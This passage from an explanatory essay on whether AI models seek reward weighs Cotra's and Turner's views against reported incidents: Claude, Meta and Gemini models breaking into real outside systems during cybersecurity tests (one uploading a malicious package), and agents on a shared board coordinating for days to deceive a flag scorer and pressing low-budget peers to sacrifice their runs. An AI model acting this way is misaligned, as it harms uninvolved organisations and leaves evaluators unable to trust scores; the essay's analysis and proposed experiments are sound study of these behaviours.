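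The illustration assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly between environments and the tricks don't carry over at all. It also gives the same advantage to any other habit that works everywhere, such as reading instructions carefully or checking the finished work. Reward-seeking should do better than these honest habits only where it gets more reward, which is mostly where the scorer makes mistakes. Developers who use varied training therefore have a particular reason to make their scorers accurate, because small errors in many environments can all reward the same strategy.

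This matters for Cotra's argument because she assumed companies would train models on diverse tasks. If the mathematics holds for large models, the method she described is more likely than the narrow training Turner mostly had in mind to produce a model that thinks about its scorer.

### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three, each affecting a different organisation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

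The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents disclosed by then partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

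The misleading instructions are a partial excuse, because a model that really believed it was in a simulation would not have thought it was breaking into anyone's computer. The excuse is weaker in a separate incident at AISI, where staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

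Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

These incidents show that models from several companies will cross security boundaries while working on a task, but not that the models were seeking reward. Anthropic's account describes models trying to complete their assigned hacking challenges, and it reports no attempt to reach a scorer or alter a record. The models were supposed to break into computers in these tests, but they also broke into computers that weren't part of the assignment.

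The simplest explanation is that the models were trying to complete the task, but they would have behaved the same way if they had been trying to get a passing score. In a test like the one at AISI, a model completes the task by retrieving a flag and passes by submitting it. An experimenter could distinguish the two goals by telling a model partway through that it had already passed, then checking whether it kept working on the task.

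For Cotra's prediction, the incidents are stronger evidence of what models are willing to do than of why they do it. A model that will enter a stranger's server to finish a task might also enter its developer's reward database if it had a reason to, but the incidents don't show that it has one.

### What the Hugging Face agents seem to have wanted

The Hugging Face agents behaved quite differently. The flags they derived on the first night would have been enough for an agent that only wanted the flag. An agent that wanted to solve the task as instructed would have kept looking for a proper solution or reported that there wasn't one. Some did keep looking. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents working together on valid solutions dominated the board in its early hours, and some teamed up with others that had the same task. By July 10 most of the messages were about fooling the scorer.

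Wanting a passing score fits this best of the three motives, since it explains why the agents spent days working to deceive the scorer. They apparently took no interest in editing their written reasoning, although a scorer with access to their full transcripts could have read that too. They seem to have been working to pass one particular check, without thinking very carefully about what else the scorer might see.

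The evidence that the agents wanted reward is weaker. The scores in this test didn't affect training, so an agent that wanted only reward, and knew this, should have lost interest in them. But the agents may not have known this, or may not have distinguished between a test and training. OpenAI has reported that late in an earlier model's training, the model's reasoning about graders could become so elaborate that researchers had trouble telling whether it thought it was being trained. The Hugging Face agents might also have learned to pursue passing scores because those had always led to reward, and continued when they no longer did, as Turner's account would predict.

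These agents were reward-seeking under the broad definition that Højmark and colleagues use, because their beliefs about a scorer drove what they did. Whether they also meet Turner's stricter test is still unknown, because no one has reported an agent that had to choose between reward and a passing score.

The sacrifices are harder to explain if each agent wanted only to pass its own test. Recruiters on the board looked for agents running out of budget and pressed them to join experiments that would probably end their runs. One recruiter told an agent that it was already poisoned and would lose no "scoring value" by taking part, while the experiment could save hundreds of others. The recruiter argued as if passing was what mattered, but it counted other agents' scores as well as that agent's own.

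Such an appeal might work on an agent that wanted ExploitGym tasks to pass, whoever submitted them. It might also work on an agent that had picked up a habit of helping others during OpenAI's teamwork training, even if the habit no longer depended on reward. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", and partly because they expected the board's research into cheating to be broadly useful.

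The sacrifices therefore count only weakly against a purely selfish pursuit of reward, because many of the volunteers had little left to lose. The agent that invented these experiments is better evidence, because it backed out while it still expected to pass, apparently putting its own score ahead of helping the group. But that is a single case, and to draw a firmer conclusion, researchers would need to offer the same choice to many agents with different chances of success.

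They could also tell some agents that the scorer never reads transcripts. An agent pursuing a passing score would submit its derived flag and stop, while one trying to solve the task properly would keep working or report that it couldn't solve it. But only OpenAI could run either experiment on IM1, the model that carried out most of the attack.
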